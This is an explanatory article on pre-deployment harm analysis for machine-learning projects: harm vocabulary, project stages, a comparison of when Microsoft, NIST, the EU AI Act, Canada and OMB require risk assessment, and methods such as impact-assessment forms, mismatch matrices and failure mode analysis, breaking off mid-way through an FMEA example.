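# Pre-deployment harm analysis in machine-learning projects: when to identify risks, how to record them and when to stop

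## What is pre-deployment harm analysis, and where does it fit in a machine-learning project?

Pre-deployment harm analysis means asking, before a machine-learning system is put into use, whom it could hurt, how, how badly and how likely, and what anyone could do about it. The team usually records the possible harms, the safeguards planned against them, and a decision to go ahead, change course or drop the project. Teams do this for products with a defined job, such as a model that screens loan applications. Companies that train frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time) do a version of it for systems with no single job. The analysis can start very early, because much of a system's effect on people depends on its purpose, which the team often settles before writing any code.

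### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from risk management in general, and a town planning a public swimming pool can illustrate nearly all of it.

A harm is something bad that happens to someone, such as a child drowning or a swimmer catching an infection. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) defines harms as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation. Under this definition, even an accurate model can cause harm, because harm depends on how the system affects people's lives rather than on the model's error rate.

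*Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are. The town has to weigh both likelihood and severity, because drowning is rare but terrible, while stubbed toes are common but trivial.

A mitigation is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. At a town swimming pool, a fence makes drowning less likely, and a lifeguard who can resuscitate people makes an accident less severe. The risk that remains with both in place is the residual risk. NIST also describes residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, which is slightly different because a fence that halves the danger mitigates the risk without removing it. Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organisation has decided to accept, such as the risk a town accepts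 when it opens a pool.

A go/no-go decision is a formal decision at a set point on whether a project may proceed, like the council's vote before digging starts. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) places the initial decision, on whether to design, develop or deploy the system at all, after a team understands the system's context and likely impacts. NIST lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. For the pool, the council could put up a fence, buy insurance, decide not to build the pool, or open it despite the risk.

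The word "task" has a narrower meaning in machine learning. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes formulating a task as specifying what goes into a model and what comes out, how people will use it in a particular domain, or both. A spam filter takes in an email and returns "spam" or "not spam", and the mail program moves the spam to a junk folder. If the mail program instead reported the sender to the police, the model would be the same, but the task would be different and the possible harms far worse.

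### Six stages, and what each one fixes in place

Smith and five co-authors from the University of Colorado, Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI published the playbook in January 2025. They spent 16 months on it and reviewed over 100 resources and peer-reviewed articles. They also held a first brainstorming session with 18 experts from industry and academia, then got feedback from 8 experts, 5 of whom had attended that session. They do not report testing the playbook with a working team, so its support comes from the literature and expert judgement. The playbook divides a project into six stages.

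The earliest stage is problem formulation, when little or no technical work exists and executives, product managers, lawyers or personnel staff may take part along with the engineers. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines it as the translation of a real-world problem into a prediction task. For example, a bank that wants to choose borrowers decides to predict "creditworthiness" and ends up predicting the probability of a missed payment. Similarly, an employer that wants "good" sales staff cannot measure that quality, so it settles for predicting sales figures. At this stage, the team needs only a meeting to change what it will predict. Once it has started collecting sales records, switching to another definition of a good employee may require information that nobody recorded.

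At the dataset stage, the team decides what to collect, what to filter out, who labels the data and what the people in it have consented to. These choices can exclude people unintentionally. Smith and colleagues give the example of C4, a large collection of web text. Its makers filtered out documents containing "bad words", which removed a disproportionate share of text in African American and Hispanic varieties of English. By the time model design begins, the team has already paid for collection and labelling, and adding the missing people means repeating part of that work.

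Model design covers the technical choices of what sort of model to build, whether something simpler would do, and which outputs to restrict. If a team wants a multilingual model but splits text into units that suit English, the model will serve speakers of many other languages badly. Fixing this after training probably requires more training. Smith and colleagues use the term "ethical debt" for this situation, in which an early choice later forces an extensive overhaul of the system. The term is an analogy with technical debt, which programmers build up when they take shortcuts.

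Training uses most of a project's money and electricity. At this stage, the team chooses an objective function (the quantity that training is meant to improve), records the emissions, and ideally agrees in advance on which outputs would make it halt the run. If the team later traces a flaw to the data or the objective, it may have to retrain the model and pay for the compute again.

During evaluation, the team then decides what to measure, for which groups of people and in what setting, and what to leave unmeasured. Amazon built a model to filter job applicants' résumés, and it ranked women lower even with the names masked. The company found this in testing and did not deploy the model. Smith and colleagues count this as a success for evaluation, and it was, but Amazon had already done the work of building the model. If the fault had surfaced after release, it would also have harmed applicants.

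The last stage is use and monitoring, which covers safeguards, refusals of harmful requests, a person assigned to watch the model, and a way to appeal to a human. Smith and colleagues recommend addressing the risks of this stage before deployment, even though they arise afterwards. By then, users depend on the system, and if the developer has published the model, it cannot recall other people's copies.

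Real projects return to earlier stages, and Smith and colleagues call the stages iterative and cyclical. They give no figures for the cost of changing course late. The argument that this cost rises is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about how projects work. *LAAF* (2026), a survey of accountability in applications of large language models, makes the related argument that a harm a team leaves unaddressed at one stage resurfaces at the next, so harms accumulate over the life of a system.

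### How problem formulation became an ethical concern

Data miners worried about problem formulation long before it was treated as an ethical issue. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, trace the concern to "knowledge discovery in databases", a field that began holding workshops in 1989, and to CRISP-DM, a widely adopted guide to data-mining projects from 2000. The guide's first step is to understand the business goal and convert it into a data-mining problem. People in the field and the guide's writers worried more about blunders and misapplied methods than about harm to outsiders.

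The ethical version of the concern starts with the target variable, which is what a model predicts. Passi and Barocas, drawing on earlier work by Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, describe three ways the choice of target can produce discrimination. The target may be unevenly distributed between groups, harder to predict for some groups with the available data, or measured less accurately for some groups, as when police forces use arrests as a stand-in for crime. The last is the best argument for looking early, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. If both contain the same error, the model will score well in evaluation and the error will go unnoticed.

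Passi and Barocas also studied problem formulation as it happened. One of them spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, and the fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The project they describe took place at a subsidiary that collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold those details to dealers as "leads". The stated goal was to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying. After some argument, the staff agreed that a good lead was one that a given dealer would finance, so the problem became matching people to dealers.

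Then they found that few dealers shared their lending decisions. Credit scores looked like a substitute, but the company had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. According to market analysis and some industry wisdom, a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so they tried to predict which leads scored above 500. Many people fell in the 476 to 525 range, which included the cutoff, and the models did little better than chance. The company halted the project for lack of progress.

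The two versions of the problem would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have repeated the dealers' past preferences. The cut-off at 500 would have excluded everyone below it, but it might have pushed dealers to consider people they had previously passed over. Passi and Barocas do not think it obvious which is fairer, and they found that the staff never explicitly debated the question. The available data, the price of outside data and business needs shaped the formulation far more than anyone's ethical views did.

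This was one project at one company (Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in others there), and it launched nothing, so it cannot show how often a bad formulation leads to harm. But it suggests that analyzing harms only at the start may not be enough. A list of harms from the opening meetings would have described a matching system, but the team later tried to build a credit-score classifier. A harm analysis has to be redone whenever the task changes, and the people changing the task may not notice that they are doing so.

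Repeating the analysis helps only if the project can still be stopped. In January 2020, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) held a session called *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* at the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness. Campaigners were then calling for moratoria on facial recognition, and technology workers were protesting against some of their employers' sales. The organisers observed that the field had mostly worked on fixing models and systems and seldom discussed when to refuse to build them. They asked what values and mechanisms should govern such a refusal, and pointed out that the engineer who flags a project typically has no say in whether it goes ahead. *Making the Right Thing* (2025), a paper on how teams choose between early AI concepts, describes a growing recognition that some ethical problems are built into the way a system is formulated, and that these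 call for a redesign because later refinements will not remove them.

### What the playbook asks of a team

The playbook is an attempt to turn that concern into a routine. It starts with a vocabulary of harms, five families of them, which Smith and colleagues adapted largely from Shelby and colleagues' review of 172 articles and frameworks:

- Representational harms reproduce unjust beliefs about social groups, as when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returns pictures of Black women.
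- Allocative harms deprive some groups of opportunities or resources, as when advertisers target housing by race and leave some people fewer homes to choose from.
- Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for people because of who they are, as when an image generator handles prompts in English well and prompts in other languages badly.
- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people or communities, as when someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person who never agreed to it.
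- Societal harms are indirect or large in scale, and range from misinformation and lost livelihoods to environmental damage.

The families overlap, and about 80% of the articles that Shelby and colleagues coded described more than one type of harm. They also warn that a taxonomy can divert attention from harms it leaves out. For example, they list six kinds of representational harm, but the playbook's adaptation lists four and omits the one about systems that treat social categories as natural and fixed, so a team that works only from the playbook has one less prompt to consider that harm.

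Smith and colleagues advise a team to list the benefits and harms of its technology as exhaustively as it can during problem formulation, and to document every potential risk. Their checklist for that stage also covers the history of data-driven methods in the area, unintended uses, and the nuance that the team may lose in turning a goal into a machine-learning task. They recommend starting at this stage because the earlier a team foresees a problem, the better its chance of reducing it. Because many of the remedies belong to later stages, they also recommend recording the mitigations that will be needed then as planned work. Finally, they tell the team to determine when a task might be too risky to pursue.

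By its own account, the playbook gives no explicit guidance on "which consequences warrant new research design". This is partly a matter of principle, since it assumes that people hold different and equally valid values and declines to rule on right and wrong. It makes an exception for a model that predicts prison terms, where it says that best practice is not to pursue the task, but it offers no general rule for other cases. NIST also declines to prescribe a risk tolerance. Two teams could write identical lists of harms and both follow the playbook, even if one built the system and the other abandoned it. The playbook therefore leaves open how far a team should trust a list it made before building anything, what on that list should be enough to stop the work, and who has the power to stop it.

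## When in a project do the rulebooks require harms to be identified?

Smith and colleagues advise teams to start at problem formulation, but their advice is not binding. Companies, standards bodies and governments have written documents with more authority, and these differ on when the analysis is due. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, the company's 2022 internal rulebook, sets the earliest firm deadline by requiring product teams to get approval before development starts. The EU's AI Act is a law backed by fines, but its firm deadlines come later, when a developer puts a system on the market or a customer first uses it.

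Five other documents fall between advice and law. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation. The US defence department has a responsible-AI toolkit for its own projects, with an outline called *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is an international standard for carrying out an impact assessment, a structured document that records a system's purpose, the people it affects, its possible harms and the mitigations. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets rules for US federal agencies.

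The AI Act has two rows in the table because Article 9 applies to providers, who develop high-risk systems, while Article 27 applies to some deployers, who use them. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit and law enforcement.

| Document | Who must follow it | When the first analysis is due | What triggers a repeat | Approval before building? | Law or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
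| Microsoft's Standard, v2 | Microsoft teams, for all AI systems | When the team defines the product vision and requirements | A year passing, a new intended use, a new release stage | Yes | Company rule |
| NIST's framework | Nobody | In the Map function, where most users start | Changes in context, capabilities, risks or benefits | No, but Map leads to a go/no-go decision | Advice |
| US defence toolkit | Defence projects that use it | At intake, before ideation | Updates at later stages, monitoring in use | A decision to proceed comes before ideation | Advice |
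| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | At a stage the organisation chooses | The organisation's own schedule, significant changes | No | Advice |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | During development, and in any case before sale or use | Regular review, new data from monitoring | No | Law, not yet in application |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use | A change in the facts assessed | No | Law, not yet in application |
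| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Before production (guidance recommends the start of design) | A set schedule, changes in function or scope | No | Binding government policy |
| OMB M-25-21 | US federal agencies, for high-impact AI | Before deployment | Periodic reassessment | No | Binding government policy |

### Gates before building

Requirement A1.1 of Microsoft's Standard calls for the first assessment early in the project, "typically when defining the product vision and requirements". A1.2 sets a fixed deadline, requiring reviewers to go through the completed assessment before development starts and the team to get every approval it needs from them. A1.3 then requires the team to update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before the product moves to a new release stage, for example from a private preview to general sale.

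How strict this review is depends on the reviewers, whom each part of the company picks under its own compliance process. If a system is a Sensitive Use, the team must also report it to the central Office of Responsible AI, which can add requirements. A system is a Sensitive Use if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure people physically or psychologically, or restrict human rights.

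The rules are in some ways looser at the end of a project than at the start. For goals such as human oversight, a team writes its own release criteria in advance. If the finished system misses one of them, the team must consult the reviewers and plan how to manage the gap until it can be closed, but it doesn't have to delay the release. A team could therefore find it harder to start a project than to release a product that falls short of its own criteria, at least on paper.

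The car-loan project that Passi and Barocas followed is a useful test of the triggers for repeating an assessment. The staff set out to match people with dealers and ended up predicting whose credit score was above 500. A1.3 probably would not have required a new assessment, because the intended use, better leads for dealers, arguably stayed the same, the product never reached a release stage, and the annual review might not have come round in time. Requirement A3.2 comes closer. It requires the team to document what each model will output and how well that output represents the concept it stands for, so somebody would have had to write down that a score above 500 stood for a good lead. But the Standard does not list a change of target, which was the change that mattered in this case, among the occasions for a new review.

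The US defence toolkit puts a decision even earlier. In intake, the first of its seven stages, the team considers lessons from earlier projects, works out which laws, ethical frameworks and policies apply, engages the people with a stake in the project, makes the use case concrete, and then decides whether to proceed to ideation. The step called "Identify Risks & Opportunities" belongs to ideation, so the team makes this first decision before it has formally listed the risks. By then it may know enough to reject a project that is unlawful or repeats an old failure, but probably not enough to judge a particular dataset or design.

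The toolkit makes up for this by placing more work before development. During ideation, the team weighs ethical trade-offs, writes "statements of concern" and tries to reduce the risks through design. In the next stage, assessment, it reviews those statements and the planned mitigations, explores the data and checks whether AI suits the problem. Development or acquisition is only the fourth stage, so a department that buys a finished system can still complete all of these steps before it signs a contract, even though it cannot influence the vendor's early choices. The last step in the outline is to record lessons learned, which the next project can consider at intake.

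### NIST's two decisions

NIST divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, Map establishes the context and likely impacts, Measure is mostly testing, and Manage is deciding what to do about the risks. The go/no-go decision described earlier comes at the end of Map. By then, under NIST's list of outcomes, the team has documented the intended purpose and setting, the organisation's risk tolerance, the expected benefits and costs, and the likelihood and magnitude of each impact identified.

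The first item in the Manage function, Manage 1.1, calls for another decision, about whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. For this item, NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the framework's companion playbook, recommends using test results and formally weighing the system's negative risks against its benefits. It also warns that AI may not be the right solution for a given business problem.

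The decisions differ mainly in the evidence available. Suppose a bank is considering a model to screen loan applications. At the end of Map it might suspect, from other lenders' experience, that the model will turn down too many sound applicants from certain neighbourhoods. By Manage 1.1 it can have measured how often this happens. The bank could reasonably approve the project at the end of Map and then cancel it at Manage 1.1.

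However, NIST does not tie either decision to a date. Organisations may carry out the functions in any order, and the framework's actions are explicitly not a checklist. The Map decision is about whether to "design, develop, or deploy", so a company that maps a finished product's risks a month after buying it has also followed the framework. No outside reviewer has to approve anything, although the framework makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk. The organisation also sets its own schedule for periodic reviews. In principle, NIST's advice would have covered the car-loan project better than Microsoft's triggers, because organisations are supposed to keep applying Map as context, capabilities and risks evolve. But somebody at the company would still have had to notice that the task had changed.

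NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told the institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, NIST still described the revised version as "in progress", and it will update the playbook only after the framework. For now, version 1.0 of January 2023 remains the text to use.

The ordered deletions concern subject matter, so they need not alter the go/no-go decisions, but they could change which harms a team considers when making them. Version 1.0 has a category on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in risk management, and a separate item on the environmental impact of training. If NIST removes these, a team that relies on its list will have fewer prompts to look for the corresponding harms. The main page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) also announces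 an addition, an April 2026 concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

ISO/IEC 42005 is as flexible as NIST's framework. It gives guidance on when in a system's life to carry out and repeat an assessment, but leaves the schedule to the organisation. It can gain some force through a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which auditors use to certify companies and which requires impact assessments at planned intervals or when the organisation proposes significant changes. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 42001 certifications for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. A customer can require such a certificate in a contract, which gives the vendor a commercial reason to keep its assessments up to date.

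### Laws and official policies mostly wait for release or use

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and add what it learns from monitoring after release. It must remove or reduce those risks through design and development as far as is technically feasible. A provider that began this work with a finished model would struggle to comply, because it would already have made many of the design choices.

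But the Act does not require anyone's permission to start building. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The provider has to test the system before release at the latest, and it must also complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. So an authority may eventually read a file showing that the provider thought about harms from the beginning, but it has no vote at the beginning. (The Act bans some uses outright and has separate rules for general-purpose models.)

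Article 27 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Before first use, public bodies and private companies providing public services must assess how most kinds of high-risk system would affect fundamental rights. So must deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, and must update it if the facts change. After the assessment, they must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but they don't have to ask for its approval. A bank that buys a loan-screening model would do this analysis after the vendor had finished building it.

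Neither article applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). For high-risk AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, as the trade body Leaseurope (2026) noted after the final vote. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also shows the law taking full effect in 2028.

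This delay could mean that the law never requires a harm analysis for some products. A team that starts on a hiring model in December 2026 has a year to design, train and sell it before Article 9 applies. Under the Act's 2024 text, a system already on the market when the obligations begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a later deadline.

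Under EU law, the staff in the car-loan case might also have moved their project into the high-risk category by changing its target, possibly without realising it. The high-risk list covers systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. A system for matching customers to dealers might well fall outside it, but a model that predicts whether someone's credit score is above 500 looks much closer to the definition.

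Canada's directive requires a department to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before an automated decision system goes into production. The government's guidance on the questionnaire recommends completing it at the start of the design phase, and again before production to check that the answers match what the department built. A department that skipped the first round could still comply with the directive. If a high score means the system needs senior approval, that approval is for operating it.

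The American memorandum covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and complete a written impact assessment before deploying it, and they had until April 2026 to bring existing uses into line or stop them. The exceptions are small pilots and cases where an agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The Canadian and American governments are both regulating themselves, mostly as users of AI and often as buyers, so their rules naturally concentrate on the moment of use.

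### Why some documents gate building and others gate release

The rulebooks differ partly because their issuers control different activities. Microsoft can tell its employees not to start a project, a product-safety law controls what companies may sell, and OMB controls what agencies may operate. None of them could easily adopt another's deadline for identifying harms. An agency buying software, for example, usually first sees the product years after someone formulated the problem it is meant to solve.

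There is also a substantive disagreement over whether building a system should itself require permission. The case for waiting until release is that an unreleased model has usually not affected anyone outside the company. For example, Amazon dropped its résumé filter after testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have produced the same result for applicants. Requiring permission earlier might have saved Amazon some money, but it is not obvious why a legislature should care about that, and requiring a permit for every experiment would heavily burden research.

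Supporters of an earlier gate have two replies. The first is that building a system can hurt people directly. Data collection affects the people in the data, and a system that takes actions can do damage while its developers are still testing it. Microsoft warns that AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks over many steps, increase the risk of losing effective control, and that safeguards therefore also matter during testing before deployment. The AI Act's exception for real-world tests deals with part of this problem.

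The other reply is that a gate at release may be weaker than it looks, because by then the company has spent its budget and promised the product to customers. Reviewers who would have rejected the idea on paper may settle for a warning label on the finished system. If that happens often, the earlier gate also protects the public. If companies are as willing to drop finished systems as Amazon was, it mostly protects their budgets. None of the rulebooks settles this empirical question.

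The early gates have less legal force than the later ones. Microsoft's approval before development is a company policy, which the company can change. The defence toolkit's decision before ideation and Canada's assessment at the start of design are guidance. The duties that outsiders can hold an organisation to, in the AI Act and in Canada's directive, must be met before sale, production or use, so a developer that wants a gate before building will generally have to set its own.

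### Microsoft's move towards continuous oversight

Microsoft has since rewritten its Standard, the rulebook with the clearest gate before building. *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered the company's 2026 transparency report on 2 September. The report describes a "re-engineered" Standard that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on. The new version has separate requirements for models, platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Core requirements always apply, and scenario requirements apply to particular cases such as agents or frontier models. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means working out which of its capabilities or uses need further assessment.

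A new Deployer Chapter covers applications that Microsoft gets from other companies, where Microsoft's reviewers have no development to approve. The team checks whether the application falls under a Restricted Use, which rules out deployment, or a Sensitive Use, which leads to a review. It then assesses the risks of its own deployment and documents the residual risk and its reasons for proceeding. This is close to what Article 27 requires of deployers, though the reviewers and the list of concerns differ.

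Microsoft describes a larger change, from "release and point-in-time assessments toward continuous governance", and gives agents as a main reason. With traditional machine learning, a team could assess one model, its training data and a defined use. An agent may combine several models with outside tools, keep a memory of past sessions, and gain or lose permissions while running. The agent a reviewer approves in March may therefore be quite different from the one customers are using in June. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft's summary of the changes, argues that organisations must be able to see what their systems are doing and intervene, as well as assess them before deployment.

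Some of the approvals now take place while the agent is working. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. Microsoft has also published a specification for rules that software checks at set points, for example before an agent uses a tool. These controls can stop a harmful action that nobody foresaw at the planning stage, but they don't help decide whether the agent should exist, which someone still has to do earlier.

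Microsoft still reviews projects before release. From July 2025 to June 2026 it handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, nearly a quarter of the 1,900 or so since 2019, and more than 30% of them involved agents or similar autonomy. It also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, about ten every working day. To handle this volume, the company has employees answer a few factual questions, and software then assigns each project requirements that fit its level of risk. A wrong answer could presumably lead to a risky project getting lighter requirements, and Microsoft has added quality checks to the process. The totals don't measure how often reviewers turned projects down.

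It is less clear what has happened to the approval before development. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* web page describes a central process to verify that teams have addressed the risks "before release", but the new Standard's public description leaves open whether requirement A1.2 survives in some form. Microsoft does appear to start some of this work early. The company says it has brought in responsible-AI expertise earlier, and since 2025 a programme for emerging technologies has given teams early guidance on capabilities that its formal policy may not yet cover. The developers of its MAI-Image models filtered violent and abusive material out of the training data, which had to happen before training. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, accessibility specialists joined early in development and the product team worked with the Office of Responsible AI to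 identify risks before deployment. None of this shows that teams still need approval before development starts. If Microsoft has dropped A1.2, its firm deadline is now at release, roughly the same as the AI Act's.

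## How can a team find harms before anything has been built?

Microsoft's 2022 Standard called for a list of possible harms before development started, when a team has only a description of what it plans to build. Smith and colleagues want the list to be as exhaustive as possible, but that goal doesn't specify a method. A team can categorize the system's uses and the people it affects, compare the performance it needs with the performance it is likely to reach, trace failures with methods from safety engineering, or use software to search past incidents and suggest new harms. These approaches need different information and tend to find different harms, so a team should probably use more than one if it can.

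### Sorting uses and people

The simplest method needs little more than a few meetings and a form. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) works through the example of HEROS, an invented hospital system that predicts how long a surgery patient will stay. Its developers trained it on one hospital's records of medical histories, types of surgery, lengths of stay and past staffing.

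The team starts by listing every use anyone can think of, "no matter how outlandish", and comes up with five. It then sorts them into categories:

- Intended uses are the ones the team designs and tests for. Hospital staff allocate beds in the recovery wing, and administrators schedule nurses' shifts.
- Unsupported uses are ones the team can reasonably foresee but isn't designing or testing for. Insurers refuse to pay for days beyond the predicted stay, and staff turn patients away when the system predicts a full ward.
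- Misuse covers both deliberate abuse and honest mistakes. Staff hack into the system to change nurses' shifts.

The team decides that all five are Sensitive Uses, so it reports the system for central review.

For each intended use, the team then goes through ten prompts about who might be affected. Six concern people directly involved, from the staff who operate the system to anyone who might attack it, and four concern people further away, such as bystanders and patients' families. In the example, someone suggests that the patients are the end users, but a colleague points out that the staff operate the system. The team also splits surgery patients into two groups, which reveals a difference that a single entry for "patients" would have hidden. Scheduled operations follow a routine, so the model should predict those stays fairly well. Emergency patients have more varied injuries and sometimes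 no medical history, so their predictions will be worse, and the staff reading them may be under more stress.

The team leaves out past patients because their data are anonymised and the live system cannot affect them. That choice is debatable because Microsoft counts data subjects among a system's direct stakeholders, and people can sometimes be re-identified from anonymised medical records.

Next, the team takes one group at a time, writes down how that group might benefit, and uses prompts to identify possible harms. A scheduled patient could plan childcare around the predicted stay. But the patient could lose a bed too early if the software allocated beds without human approval, or if staff misunderstood the prediction. A prompt about fairness helps the team find a less obvious harm. Patients on low incomes may have a history of short stays because they could not afford longer ones, so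 the system might predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill.

Finally, the team copies every harm into one table and adds a first idea for a mitigation. For the low-income patients, it considers two goals from the Standard. The goal on quality of service involves comparing the system's performance between groups, and the goal on allocation also involves looking for gaps in who gets a bed. The team picks allocation because the system distributes a healthcare resource. A test of accuracy alone could miss the harm, because a prediction that poorer patients will go home early is accurate if they do.

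The categories also affect how closely the team looks at each use. Microsoft asks teams to complete the full table of stakeholders and harms for every intended use, but to list unsupported uses separately. An insurer's refusal to pay could hurt a patient more than a badly allocated bed, yet a team that followed the form literally might give it only one line in that list. The team can easily fix this by completing the table for the worst unsupported uses as well.

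HEROS is a teaching example, so it cannot show what real teams find. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reports a classroom study in which teams filled in one of three prominent assessment forms for a hypothetical video chatbot, either general-purpose or built to interview job candidates. The study concluded that such forms could help people imagine and mitigate harms. This is modest support, because nobody deployed the chatbots and there were no real harms to compare with the teams' lists.

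### Comparing needed and achievable performance

A list of harms does not show whether the system can work well enough to avoid them. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking this before development. A mismatch is a gap between the performance a task requires and what a model can realistically achieve. For example, a moderately accurate transcript of a voicemail is useful because the reader can guess the garbled words, but a court needs the exact wording.

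The method is based on 774 cases: 261 cases of harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. The cases of harm came mainly from two public incident databases, with similar incidents merged and deliberate misuse excluded. Five researchers labelled the causes of failure and, in weekly discussions over 12 months, reduced them to seven three-by-three grids, or matrices. The squares in each grid are coloured from red for the highest risk to blank for low risk.

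The three core matrices deal with the main judgements:

- Required Performance compares the expected performance of the model with the minimum that would create value and avoid harm.
- Disparate Performance compares the expected gap in performance between groups of people with how important it is to avoid such a gap.
- Cost of Errors compares how often the model is likely to be wrong with how serious the consequences would be.

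Performance here means how well the system meets a human need. A model could predict accurately from historical data and still be useless to a social worker if its predictions don't help with the decision they have to make.

Before placing an idea on the core matrices, a team may be unsure how well the model will perform, and two supporting matrices help with this. Data Quality compares the quality of the available data with how much bad data the task can tolerate. Model Unobservables covers factors that matter to the outcome but are missing from the data, such as a patient's visible symptoms. The other two supporting matrices help the team judge how serious errors would be. Expectation of Errors compares how often users expect mistakes with how many they can tolerate. Error Detection and Mitigation compares how easy mistakes are to spot with how much work it takes to fix them.

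Saxena and colleagues illustrate the method with two systems from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, and child-welfare staff use the score when deciding whether to investigate a call about maltreatment. A false alarm can contribute to separating a family, and a missed case can leave a child in danger. Hello Baby also predicts foster placement from public administrative records, but it carries less risk, mainly because the county uses the prediction to offer voluntary support to families with newborns. A false alarm there means an unnecessary offer of help, and families the model misses can still get services open to everyone. Both systems rely on similarly patchy data. Moderate performance is enough for Hello Baby, but the screening tool needs excellent performance, which it probably can't reach.

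The same reasoning applies to the hospital. The placements below are rough guesses because Microsoft gives no accuracy figures for HEROS, but they show how much depends on the use.

| Core matrix | Scheduled surgery, staff approve each bed | Emergency surgery, software allocates beds |
|---|---|---|
| Required Performance | Moderate performance needed, good performance expected | Excellent performance needed, moderate performance expected |
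| Disparate Performance | A gap is likely for low-income patients and important to avoid | The same gap, and thin records could make it worse |
| Cost of Errors | Fairly few errors, and staff can correct many of them | More errors, and nobody checks before a patient loses a bed |

A team could reasonably respond by starting with scheduled surgery and keeping staff in charge of the beds. That would do little about the disparity, since staff who trusted the predictions might also send poorer patients home early. Judging by the supporting matrices, this is hard to catch because the records do not include whether a patient could afford to stay or has help at home, and a premature discharge may only become apparent when the patient returns.

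Saxena and colleagues already knew how their six worked examples had turned out when they placed them on the matrices, so the examples show that the method can explain failures, which is easier than predicting them. About 28 outside researchers and practitioners gave feedback, but the paper does not describe a team using the matrices on a product not yet built.

Estimates of achievable performance also go out of date. One of the six examples was a bot that wrote entertainment articles for the website Gizmodo and made mistakes in a list of Star Wars films and shows. Such a list requires an understanding of time, which the paper described in 2025 as "beyond LLM capabilities". Current models can handle that sort of list, so a team would have to reassess the bot's placement today. The importance of errors in a child-welfare decision has not changed in this way. A team should date its estimates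 of performance. Whether a poor estimate is reason enough to drop a task is a separate judgement.

### Tracing failures with safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices routinely look for failures before the product is finished. Two of their methods can work for machine learning if the team has at least a sketch of the system.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of the system's functions or the steps in a process. For each one, the team writes down:

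1. how it could go wrong, which is the failure mode;
2. the effect, with a score from 1 to 10 for severity;
3. the cause, with a score from 1 to 10 for how likely it is to occur;
4. the existing means of detecting the failure, with a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means detection is least likely.

It then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

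Suppose the hospital team considers the step "predict the length of stay". One possible failure is predicting too short a stay for a poor patient. The team might score it 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and, because the prediction will look accurate, 8 for detection. Multiplying these scores gives 320. A system outage might score 7 for severity, 3 for occurrence and, because everybody notices it at once, 1 for detection, which gives 21. The team would therefore work on the predictions first.

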